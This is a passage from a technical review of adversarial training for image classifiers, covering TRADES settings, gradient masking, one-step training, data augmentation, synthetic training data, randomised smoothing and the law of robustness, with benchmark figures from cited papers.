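| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by one point and reduced clean accuracy by two. On MNIST digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2%, so the right value depends on the task.

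### A current recipe

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026. Their settings, most of which came from an earlier leading method, are a reasonable starting point for anyone training against perturbations of up to 8/255.

- **Attack.** PGD takes ten steps of 2/255 from a random start. The allowed range for each pixel value is 16/255 wide, and ten steps cover up to 20/255, so the attack can cross from one limit to the other. The seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used covered only 14/255.
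- **Budget.** The training budget equals the one in the test. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well against smaller perturbations than those in training, but the MNIST network failed sharply against slightly larger ones.
- **Loss.** TRADES with β = 5, plus label smoothing of 0.1. Smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with 91%, and gives each of the other nine classes 1%, which discourages extreme confidence.
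- **Learning rate.** This number scales every weight update. It follows a cyclic schedule with a cosine-shaped decline, so that the last updates are small. Bartoldson and colleagues set it to 0.3 for datasets of up to 10 million images and to 0.1 for their largest, with 300 million.
- **Batches and optimiser.** Each batch contains 1,024 images, or 2,048 for datasets above 10 million. The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent with momentum of 0.9, which carries over part of the previous update, and a small penalty on large weights.
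- **Weight averaging.** The program keeps a second copy of the weights. After each update, the copy becomes 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times the new weights, so it mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. The average smooths out the noise of individual batches.

### How the gains have held up

RobustBench gives AutoAttack scores for all three generations of the method:

| | Mądry and colleagues (2017) | Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) |
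|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | worst-case loss | TRADES, β = 6 | TRADES, β = 5 |
| PGD steps in training | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | 84.92% | 93.68% |
| Robust accuracy | 44.04% | 53.08% | 73.71% |

The first two are now mainly of historical interest, but their reported scores have held up well. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and a wide network trained by their method still scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6%. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered their score by only another 0.2 points, whereas AutoAttack's more varied attacks lowered it by more than 3. By comparison, thermometer encoding fell from a reported 50% to zero.

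The increase from 53% to 74% is partly due to better settings, but the 2024 network is also far larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images.

### Gradient masking inside TRADES

Adversarial training can still produce a network that only looks robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network repeatedly on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, changing only the random seed. One run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, which is an ordinary gap. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

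The second run also had higher clean accuracy, so a developer who compared the two runs by clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would have chosen the worse network. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced that network's accuracy to 12.2%, far below its accuracy under PGD. Such a gap is a typical sign of gradient masking.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. At β = 3, every run was unstable with a batch size of 128, and none was with a batch size of 512. With a batch size of 128, reducing the learning rate to 0.01 also prevented instability at β = 3, but not at β = 1. On CIFAR-10, one in six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at the higher values.

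Their explanation concerns the second term of the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the original and attacked images. PGD training instead compares the output on the attacked image with a fixed label. Because both outputs in the TRADES term can change, training may reduce the penalty by making the gradient useless to the attack rather than by making the output stable. In one failing run, the network briefly classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones. Researchers had already abandoned a related method, logit pairing, because it masked gradients.

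A developer can detect the problem during training by estimating how much further the loss could rise from the point where PGD stopped. For a budget ε, an original image x and a final attacked image x′ with gradient g, this estimate is

ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. It is zero if every pixel value with a non-zero gradient has already moved to the limit that the gradient favours. In the failing runs it jumped while PGD accuracy hardly changed.

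Some runs recovered on their own after a difficult batch caused a large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this effect by adding random noise to the first ten batches of the next pass through the data whenever the estimate exceeded a threshold. With the same seeds, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, which is about the same as in stable runs.

The large batches and β = 5 in Bartoldson and colleagues' recipe are safe choices according to these results, but its learning rates are higher than any that Li and colleagues tried. Anyone who lowers β to regain clean accuracy, or trains on many classes, should compare the model's accuracy under Square Attack and PGD before trusting a checkpoint.

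### Cost and one-step training

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. A rough count gives the same figure if a forward pass through the network, a backward pass to the input and the calculation of the weight gradients each count as one unit of work. A normal iteration needs all three. A PGD step needs only the first two, so ten steps take 20 units. TRADES needs one more unit for a forward pass on the unaltered image, and six for an update that uses both versions of the image. The total is 27 units, nine times the three units of a normal iteration.

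With a single FGSM step and no TRADES term, the same count gives five units, less than twice the computation of normal training. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the current interest in single-step training to Wong and colleagues (2020), whose method takes the step from a random starting point. An earlier method by Shafahi and colleagues adds almost no computation for the attack because it uses one backward pass for both the perturbation and the weight update.

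On RobustBench, the one-step network of Wong and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, within one percentage point of the larger network trained with Mądry and colleagues' multi-step method. This comparison favours one-step training, because training practice had improved in the meantime. More recent multi-step PGD training achieves nearly 47% with a network of similar size.

### Catastrophic overfitting

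One-step training can also fail suddenly, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the data, and often within one, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Clean accuracy often does not reveal the failure, so a developer who tracks only clean and FGSM accuracy sees an apparent improvement.

Mądry and colleagues had already recorded the result in 2017. Their wide network, trained on FGSM examples, scored 90.3% on unaltered images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The FGSM images had become easier to classify than the originals. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them.

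Teymourian and colleagues tested such a network by varying the size of the FGSM step. The network had been trained on steps of 8/255, and its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. Training had reduced the loss near the end of the 8/255 step but left a region closer to the original image where the network gave wrong answers. PGD finds this region because it moves in small steps, whereas a one-step attack jumps over it.

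Most remedies do one of three things:

- They add randomness, so that training reaches more than one distance from the image. Wong and colleagues' random start does this. N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues (2022), uses stronger noise and no longer clips the result back to the budget.
- They penalise a curved loss, so that a single step remains a good approximation to the worst perturbation. GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), rewards gradients that point the same way throughout the allowed region, at the price of extra computation.
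- They adapt the step size to the current shape of the loss.

SORA belongs to the last group. It compares the input gradients before and after the FGSM step, which takes almost no computation. If the loss is nearly linear, the two gradients point in the same direction. In one CIFAR-10 run with plain FGSM, their alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. That leaves enough time for a program to react, but not for a person watching the run.

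SORA uses the gradients to set the step size α:

α = min(α_max, α₀ / (1 − r)), where r = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁.

Here g is the gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it. If the gradient has not changed, r equals 1 and the program uses the largest step, 16/255. With α₀ = 0.02, the step is 0.04, or about 10/255, when r is 0.5, and about 5/255 when r is 0. The program then draws a separate random step between zero and α for each pixel value. To avoid extra passes, it uses a running average of r from earlier batches.

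On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost throughout, which suggests that this benchmark hardly tests the problem SORA is meant to solve. Differences between the methods appeared on other data. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, the figures were 18.6% and 15.5%. Teymourian and colleagues used one fixed configuration for each method. They also searched for better settings for the older methods on PathMNIST, but found none that worked there without doing much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

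The adaptive step accounts for most of the benefit. Without it, accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw for each pixel value lowered it by only 0.2 points. SORA's 10-point gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack on these images is about twice the usual gap for multi-step training on CIFAR-10. The images may explain the difference, but it is large enough to justify checking for gradient masking.

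### What newer losses add

Researchers have proposed many changes to the training loss since TRADES. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) first examined the training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack with only a tenth of the budget can fool. Training with smaller perturbations on these images improved the network's clean accuracy and hardly changed its robust accuracy. Using smaller perturbations on the remaining images reduced robust accuracy considerably.

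Their method therefore uses a smaller perturbation budget for images near the decision boundary. It also makes two augmented versions of an image, attacks both and blends the results. An added loss term penalises the network when its output on this blend differs from the same blend of its outputs on the two versions before the attack.

The loss was compared with four established losses on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and averaging results over three runs. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies, and Cons-AT trains the network to give similar outputs on two attacked versions of an image.

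| Loss | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.9% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 52.1% | 47.6% |
| MART | 77.9% | 53.6% | 46.7% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 54.6% | 47.9% |

Robust Alignment outperforms PGD training by 2.7 points under PGD attack, but by only 1.2 points under AutoAttack. MART outperforms PGD training by almost two points under PGD attack, but has no advantage under AutoAttack. Some of the apparent gain from a new loss is therefore resistance to the kind of attack used in training. Robust Alignment's 0.2-point lead over Cons-AT is no larger than the variation between runs.

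Wang and colleagues also added their method to a stronger training set-up with weight averaging, using a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18. The method reached 51.65% under AutoAttack, against 50.75% for the best of 11 other methods. PGD training with weight averaging and no new loss reached 49.89%, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Three of the methods, which vary the budget or the weight given to each image, scored below 40%. The figures come from several papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

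Years of work on the loss have therefore improved on plain PGD training with averaged weights by about two points. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the 2019 TRADES loss and scored 20 points higher than the original TRADES result, mainly by changing the training data and network size.

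## Data augmentation and extra training data

People use "data augmentation" for three practices that protect a network to very different degrees. Randomly varying the existing images in ordinary training, for instance by cropping them or adding noise, gives almost no protection against an attacker. In adversarial training, the same kind of variation has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points. Adding new images to adversarial training, either photographs or the output of a generative model, has raised it by about ten points.

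The common random changes are simple:

- Cropping adds a four-pixel border to the image and cuts out a random piece of the original size. Flipping mirrors the image.
- Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
- Cutout blanks out a patch of the image.
- Mixup blends two whole images and their labels. A blend of 80% cat and 20% truck gets the target "80% cat, 20% truck".
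- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.

### Why training on noise does not stop an attacker

Gaussian noise is the form of data augmentation that looks most like a defence, because adversarial perturbations often resemble faint noise. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) made ten noisy copies of every training image, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a network in only one direction per image, whereas noise covers many directions with almost no extra computation. In some networks they also capped the activation function at 1.

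On MNIST, their defended network kept 74.0% accuracy under a white-box FGSM attack, compared with 52.1% for an undefended network, and the attack needed perturbations about twice as large. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy on FGSM examples made on another network from 51.6% to 60.0%. However, they reported results for stronger attacks only with examples made on another network, and on CIFAR-10 the defended network did slightly worse than the undefended one against the strongest of these attacks.

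Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence and ran their existing L2 attack on it without any changes. The attack succeeded on every image. They measured the average L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example for a randomly chosen wrong class:

| | Undefended | Noise training | Noise training and capped activation |
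|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.04 | 2.66 | 2.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The attacker therefore had to change a CIFAR-10 image by about a fifth more, still too little for a person to notice.

With σ = 0.05 on 3,072 pixel values, the training noise has a typical L2 length of 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8, four times the length of the perturbations that fool the network. But the noise spreads over all 3,072 directions, so it moves the image by only about 0.05 along any one of them. If the decision boundary near an image is flat and 0.15 away, random noise crosses it about once in 740 tries, so moving the boundary further away would prevent almost no errors during training. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary crosses it every time with a change just over 0.15 long. The average distance in the undefended CIFAR-10 network was already 0.56, so increasing it would have helped little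 against noise of this size.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise does give real protection if the classifier also uses it when making predictions. This method, randomised smoothing, has three steps:

1. Train a network f on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. To classify an image x, make many copies of it with fresh noise of the same σ, and run f on each copy.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

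Let p₁ be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the outcome of the vote. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal random number stays below with probability p. The runner-up's probability can be at most 1 − p₁, which gives a slightly looser but simpler formula, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes:

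R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the tester also knows that the runner-up gets at most 5% of the votes, the full formula gives R = 0.73.

The guarantee holds because when an attacker moves the image, its cloud of noisy copies moves too, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. The winning class loses votes fastest if the boundary of f is a flat surface at right angles to the move. In that case, a move of length r reduces the class's share to Φ(1.28 − r/0.5), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The share falls to 75% after a move of 0.3 and to 50% after a move of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

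This proves that a given image resists any attack within the radius, which adversarial training cannot do. However, an attacker with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 can change all 3,072 values, giving a total change with an L2 length of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 guarantees resistance only to L-infinity changes of up to about 3/255. More noise increases the radius for a given p₁, but it makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p₁.

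The tester also has to estimate p₁ from samples. If the model gives 1,000 noisy copies the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, note that smoothing usually takes several thousand predictions per input, which is too slow for many uses.

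### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training normally includes crops and flips. Researchers tried stronger augmentation to reduce robust overfitting, but for several years they found that it did not help. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that, after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps reducing the loss on attacked training images but increases it on attacked test images. This robust overfitting seldom has an equivalent in ordinary training.

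In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the data. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.4% after 91 passes but 45.3% after the last, when its robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images. Clean accuracy fell by only two points, so a developer who monitored clean accuracy alone would have missed most of the loss in robustness.

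The standard remedy is early stopping. The developer sets aside some images, attacks them with PGD after each training epoch, and keeps the version of the network that does best. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the robust error from 31.1% to 28.4% for L2 perturbations of up to 128/255. With early stopping, the original PGD training matched the best methods of the time, so some of the advantage of newer losses may have come from when training stopped.

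Prach and Lampert constructed an extreme case in which robust accuracy needs more data than clean accuracy. Each example is a list of numbers that are all +1 or −1, except for the last, which is tiny. An arbitrary rule determines the label from the large numbers, and the sign of the tiny number always matches the label. An ordinary learner can therefore classify every example correctly using only that sign. An attacker can set the tiny number to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the arbitrary rule from examples.

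For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large numbers, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these, and any learner can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy therefore stays below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Real images follow far more regular rules, but Prach and Lampert found a milder form of the same problem in CIFAR-10. When they kept only the directions in which the images hardly vary, which a robust classifier cannot use, ordinary networks still classified the images well. They also trained networks whose design strictly limits how much a change in the input can alter the output. These networks could fit the training images robustly but did much worse on new ones, and more training data reliably narrowed the gap.

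### Augmentation with weight averaging

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation helps adversarial training if the program also averages the network's weights over many updates. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with the TRADES loss and early stopping, then tested it with AutoAttack's gradient attacks and an additional targeted attack:

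| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | Robust accuracy with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

With averaging, CutMix was three points better than plain crops, but without it CutMix was slightly worse, which explains why earlier researchers had dismissed it. Scores varied by less than half a point over ten training runs per setting, so the difference was not due to chance.

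Averaging weights works much like taking a vote among successive versions of the network, which helps most when the versions are equally accurate but make different errors. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level late in training while the errors kept changing. When Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions from one run on the 10,000 test images, each made about 890 errors that neither of the others made. With crops alone, later versions overfitted and made the average worse, so the best average covered only about the last 130 updates. With CutMix, results kept improving as the average covered more updates.

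Mixup gained only 0.9 points over crops. It worked best when the blend stayed close to one of the originals. CutMix and Cutout worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide in an image 32 pixels wide. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys edges and fine textures that a robust network needs, while a pasted patch leaves them intact within each region. Inverting colours or reducing their number also lowered robust accuracy, which fits this explanation.

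CutMix raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 50.5% to 52.3% but lowered its clean accuracy from 83.1% to 80.6%, while larger WideResNets improved on both. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, it added only half a percentage point of robust accuracy, probably because a pasted patch can add a second readable digit. AutoAugment and RandAugment, augmentation schemes that researchers had tuned for ordinary training, raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, so the best augmentation for ordinary training may not be the best for adversarial training.

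### New images, real and synthetic

Extra photographs help much more than altered copies. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the same work, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added 500,000 images from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 63.1% on a WideResNet-28-10, and robust overfitting disappeared. The collection's maintainers have withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.

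Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, obtained much of this gain without any new photographs:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Draw a million or more new images from the generator.
3. Label them with the ordinary classifier.
4. Run adversarial training on batches that mix original and generated images.

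Although the generator is trained only on the training set, it can produce plausible images that fall between and around the originals. To test this, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each method and looked for the most similar image to each one in the training set, the test set and the other new images. For mixup, the closest match was a training image 90% of the time and a test image only 4% of the time. For a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, the figures were 29.3% and 29.2%, so its images were about as close to unseen photographs as to those it was trained on.

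The results depend on the generator. With a million images from each generator, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 55.5% with a variational autoencoder, 56.0% with BigGAN, 58.2% with StyleGAN2 and 60.7% with the diffusion model DDPM. Even very blurry images, drawn from a bell curve fitted to the pixels of each class, added 0.9 points when they made up a fifth of each batch. The labels can also be imperfect, since the diffusion images still brought the network to 58.2% when the classifier that labelled them was only 74.5% accurate.

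Several groups have settled on a mixture of about 30% original and 70% generated images. Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used it with a million diffusion images, though Wang's group used 20% originals with larger sets. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) also found 30% originals best for networks with proven guarantees. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) instead used equal numbers of original and synthetic images in each batch, which doubled training time regardless of how many synthetic images there were. Wang's group avoided that increase by keeping each pass through the training data at 50,000 images, of which 15,000 were originals at the 30% setting.

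### One architecture, four training sets

RobustBench lists several versions of the WideResNet-70-16, a large network with about 267 million weights, compared with 36 million in a WideResNet-28-10. All four networks below were trained without extra photographs. The numbers of passes come from Wang and colleagues.

| Synthetic images | Generator | Passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
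| None | – | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | DDPM | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million | EDM, a newer diffusion model | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so this gain does not come from trading one for the other, as adjusting β in TRADES does. The last network used half as many images as the third and performed better.

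The 13.6-point increase came only partly from the extra data, because the training recipes also changed. The network that reached 64.20% also used CutMix. In the 2021 ablation, CutMix alone raised the architecture's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07%, a million DDPM images alone raised it to 63.58%, and both together raised it to 64.20%, so CutMix added only 0.6 points when the synthetic images were already used. On the smaller WideResNet-28-10 it added nothing, and with the better EDM images it reduced robust accuracy from 63.4% to 62.8%.

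Wang and colleagues' experiments help to separate the other causes. With one million EDM images and 400 passes, the WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.54%, about two points more than with one million DDPM images. Most of this difference probably comes from the generator, although they also labelled the images differently. They generated each EDM image for a chosen class, so they did not need a classifier to label it.

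Once there are enough synthetic images, the length of training matters more than their number. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 passes, increasing the set from 1 million to 50 million images added 1.2 points. With 20 million images, increasing the passes from 400 to 2,400 added 3.6 points, nearly all of it by pass 1,600. Without synthetic images, longer training made the network worse.

Image quality also affects robust accuracy. It is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more similar. With five denoising steps, EDM's images had an FID of 35.5, and the network trained with them reached 57.8% robust accuracy. With 20 steps, the FID was 1.8 and robust accuracy was 63.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues later included image quality in a formula for predicting robust accuracy. However, FID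 is an imperfect predictor. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM, but the network trained with its images had 2.6 points lower robust accuracy.

### Using the generator's internal features

A diffusion model can contribute more than its finished images. To remove noise from a picture, it has to compute internal features that describe what the picture shows. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use these features as an additional training target. The diffusion model, whose weights stay fixed, receives the original image with a little noise. The classifier receives the attacked image, and a small extra network translates its features into the diffusion model's format. The loss becomes

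L = L_AT − λ · cos(h(x′), d(x)).

L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, h(x′) is the classifier's translated features for the attacked image, and d(x) is the diffusion model's features. The cosine is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction, and λ, set to 1.2 in the paper, controls the strength of the term. After training, the developer discards the diffusion model and the extra network, so classification takes no longer than before.

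| Synthetic images | Network | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2, a vision transformer | 71.31% | 72.03% |

The gain is largest without synthetic images, so the features and the images probably supply some of the same information. With 20 million images, a modified loss called IKL had already reached 67.75%, only 0.1 points less, though its clean accuracy was one point lower. The method also helped on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, where one network rose from 49.4% to 51.8% without synthetic images and from 54.3% to 56.4% with four million.

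Huang and colleagues tested whether training on noisy images was enough to explain the benefit. They trained the diffusion model's encoder architecture to classify noisy images and used its features as the target. Robust accuracy was 62.6%, lower than the 63.35% the network reached without a target. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the diffusion model having learned to generate images.

They also question whether image quality is the main reason that synthetic data helps. Earlier work had found diffusion images easier to classify than real ones, and Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on diffusion images concentrate class information in fewer directions. They leave this possible explanation for further investigation.

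### Does more data help without adversarial training?

Many large image models are trained on far more images than any of these networks, but not on adversarial examples. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They counted how often a change to an image turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The changes included random perturbations, overlaid geometric patterns, added objects, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings.

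Across the models, the average success rate of these attacks in per cent was roughly

55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

A tenfold increase in data corresponds to a drop of about three points in the attack success rate. The whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images therefore corresponds to a drop of about 13 points, which is about the same as for a single tenfold increase in model size. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so the formula for data probably includes some of the effect of size.

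The choice of images could matter as much as their number. The best model, a version of DINOv2 trained on a curated collection, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well. Most CLIP models, which are trained on captioned web images, did worse than the size of their training sets would predict.

These attacks had no fixed budget and did not use the models' gradients, so the results provide little evidence about worst-case changes within 8/255. They are useful to someone who expects unusual or damaged pictures, but defending against an attacker with access to the model still requires adversarial training, however large the dataset.

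### Which data to get first

For a small labelled dataset like CIFAR-10, the best first purchase is a good diffusion model trained on it and about ten to twenty generated images per original. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a WideResNet-28-10, always with 400 passes:

| Generated images | Pass with the best result | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
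| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The first 500,000 images added more than eight points, while the next 49.5 million added less than two. A million EDM images did about as well as the 500,000 real photographs in the 2021 experiments. Developers should therefore spend computation on better images, longer training or a larger network before generating more images.

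A generator cannot make up for a lack of variety in its own training data. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, adding a million images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. With a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet, from which TinyImageNet is drawn, robust accuracy reached 31.3%. In such a case, it is better to obtain real photographs of the right subjects, or a generator already trained on them. Labels matter less because an ordinary classifier can supply them.

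The table also shows when more data has stopped helping. If robust accuracy peaks early in training and then falls, the network is overfitting and needs more images. If it is highest at the end of training, data is no longer the main limit. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points between repeated runs, so the 0.1-point gain from going from 10 million to 20 million images is too small to distinguish from chance.

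The next test is to train for longer on the same images. If robust accuracy rises, the network had not yet learned all it could from them. If it stays level, the network may be too small to use more data. In an early example of this limit, adding CutMix to the 500,000 real photographs lowered the robust accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10 from 63.1% to 62.1%, but raised that of the larger WideResNet-70-16 from 65.9% to 66.6%.

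## Larger and over-parameterised networks

A network is over-parameterised if it has more parameters (adjustable weights) than it needs to fit its training data. As a rule of thumb, fitting n labels takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million parameters, about 720 per image. A theorem suggests that a classifier needs far more than n parameters to ensure that small changes to an image have only a small effect on its output. In experiments, however, extra parameters have protected networks against worst-case attacks only when combined with adversarial training, and they have helped most when training data was plentiful.

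### The law of robustness

The theorem concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 1, and any positive score means "cat". If its Lipschitz constant is 5, an attacker has to change the image by at least 0.2 to bring the score to zero. If the constant is 50, a change of 0.02 may be enough.

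Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small model cannot fit noisy data and also have a small Lipschitz constant. Take n training examples, each a list of d numbers with a label that contains some random noise. Suppose a function f with p parameters fits these labels more closely than the noise level, which means that it has partly memorised the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

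Lip(f) ≳ √(nd/p).

The full statement also includes constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise level the fit goes. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring the constants, and with images rescaled to a length of about 1, the formula gives these lower limits:

| Parameters | nd/p | Lower limit on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
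| 50,000 | 3,072 | 55 |
| 6 million | 25.6 | 5.1 |
| 36 million | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 267 million | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Halving the limit takes four times as many parameters. Once p reaches nd, the limit is about 1 and barely restricts the model, because any function that separates images about one unit apart needs a constant of roughly that size. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes d times as many parameters as just fitting it.

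The proof rests on how unlikely a smooth function is to fit random labels by luck:

1. In many dimensions, the values of a smooth function cluster tightly around their average. If the labels are +1 and −1, a function with Lipschitz constant L takes at least one of these values with a probability of only about exp(−d/L²).
2. If both labels are common, the chance that this function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
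3. Among N different functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large.
4. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors. A fit is therefore unlikely unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

Bubeck and Sellke also constructed a function that reaches the limit. It stores every training image and places a smooth bump around each one, whose height equals the image's label. This takes n(d + 1) parameters, again about 154 million for CIFAR-10. The function is zero everywhere else, so it cannot classify a new image. So a model can satisfy the law with a small Lipschitz constant and still have no useful robust accuracy on test images.

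### What the theorem assumes

Bubeck and Sellke measured distance with the L2 norm, while perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 usually use the L-infinity norm. They expect a similar law to hold for L-infinity but did not prove it. Their proof also requires noisy labels, because without noise a small model might fit every label with a smooth function. For real data, they suggest treating the difficult part of the task as noise, meaning the few per cent of images that a good ordinary model gets wrong.

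The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, the clustering property used in the first step of the proof. For any bounded function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value lies at least t from its average must be at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Points drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution or uniformly from a sphere meet this condition, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. Bubeck and Sellke give reasons to expect something similar for photographs but do not prove it.

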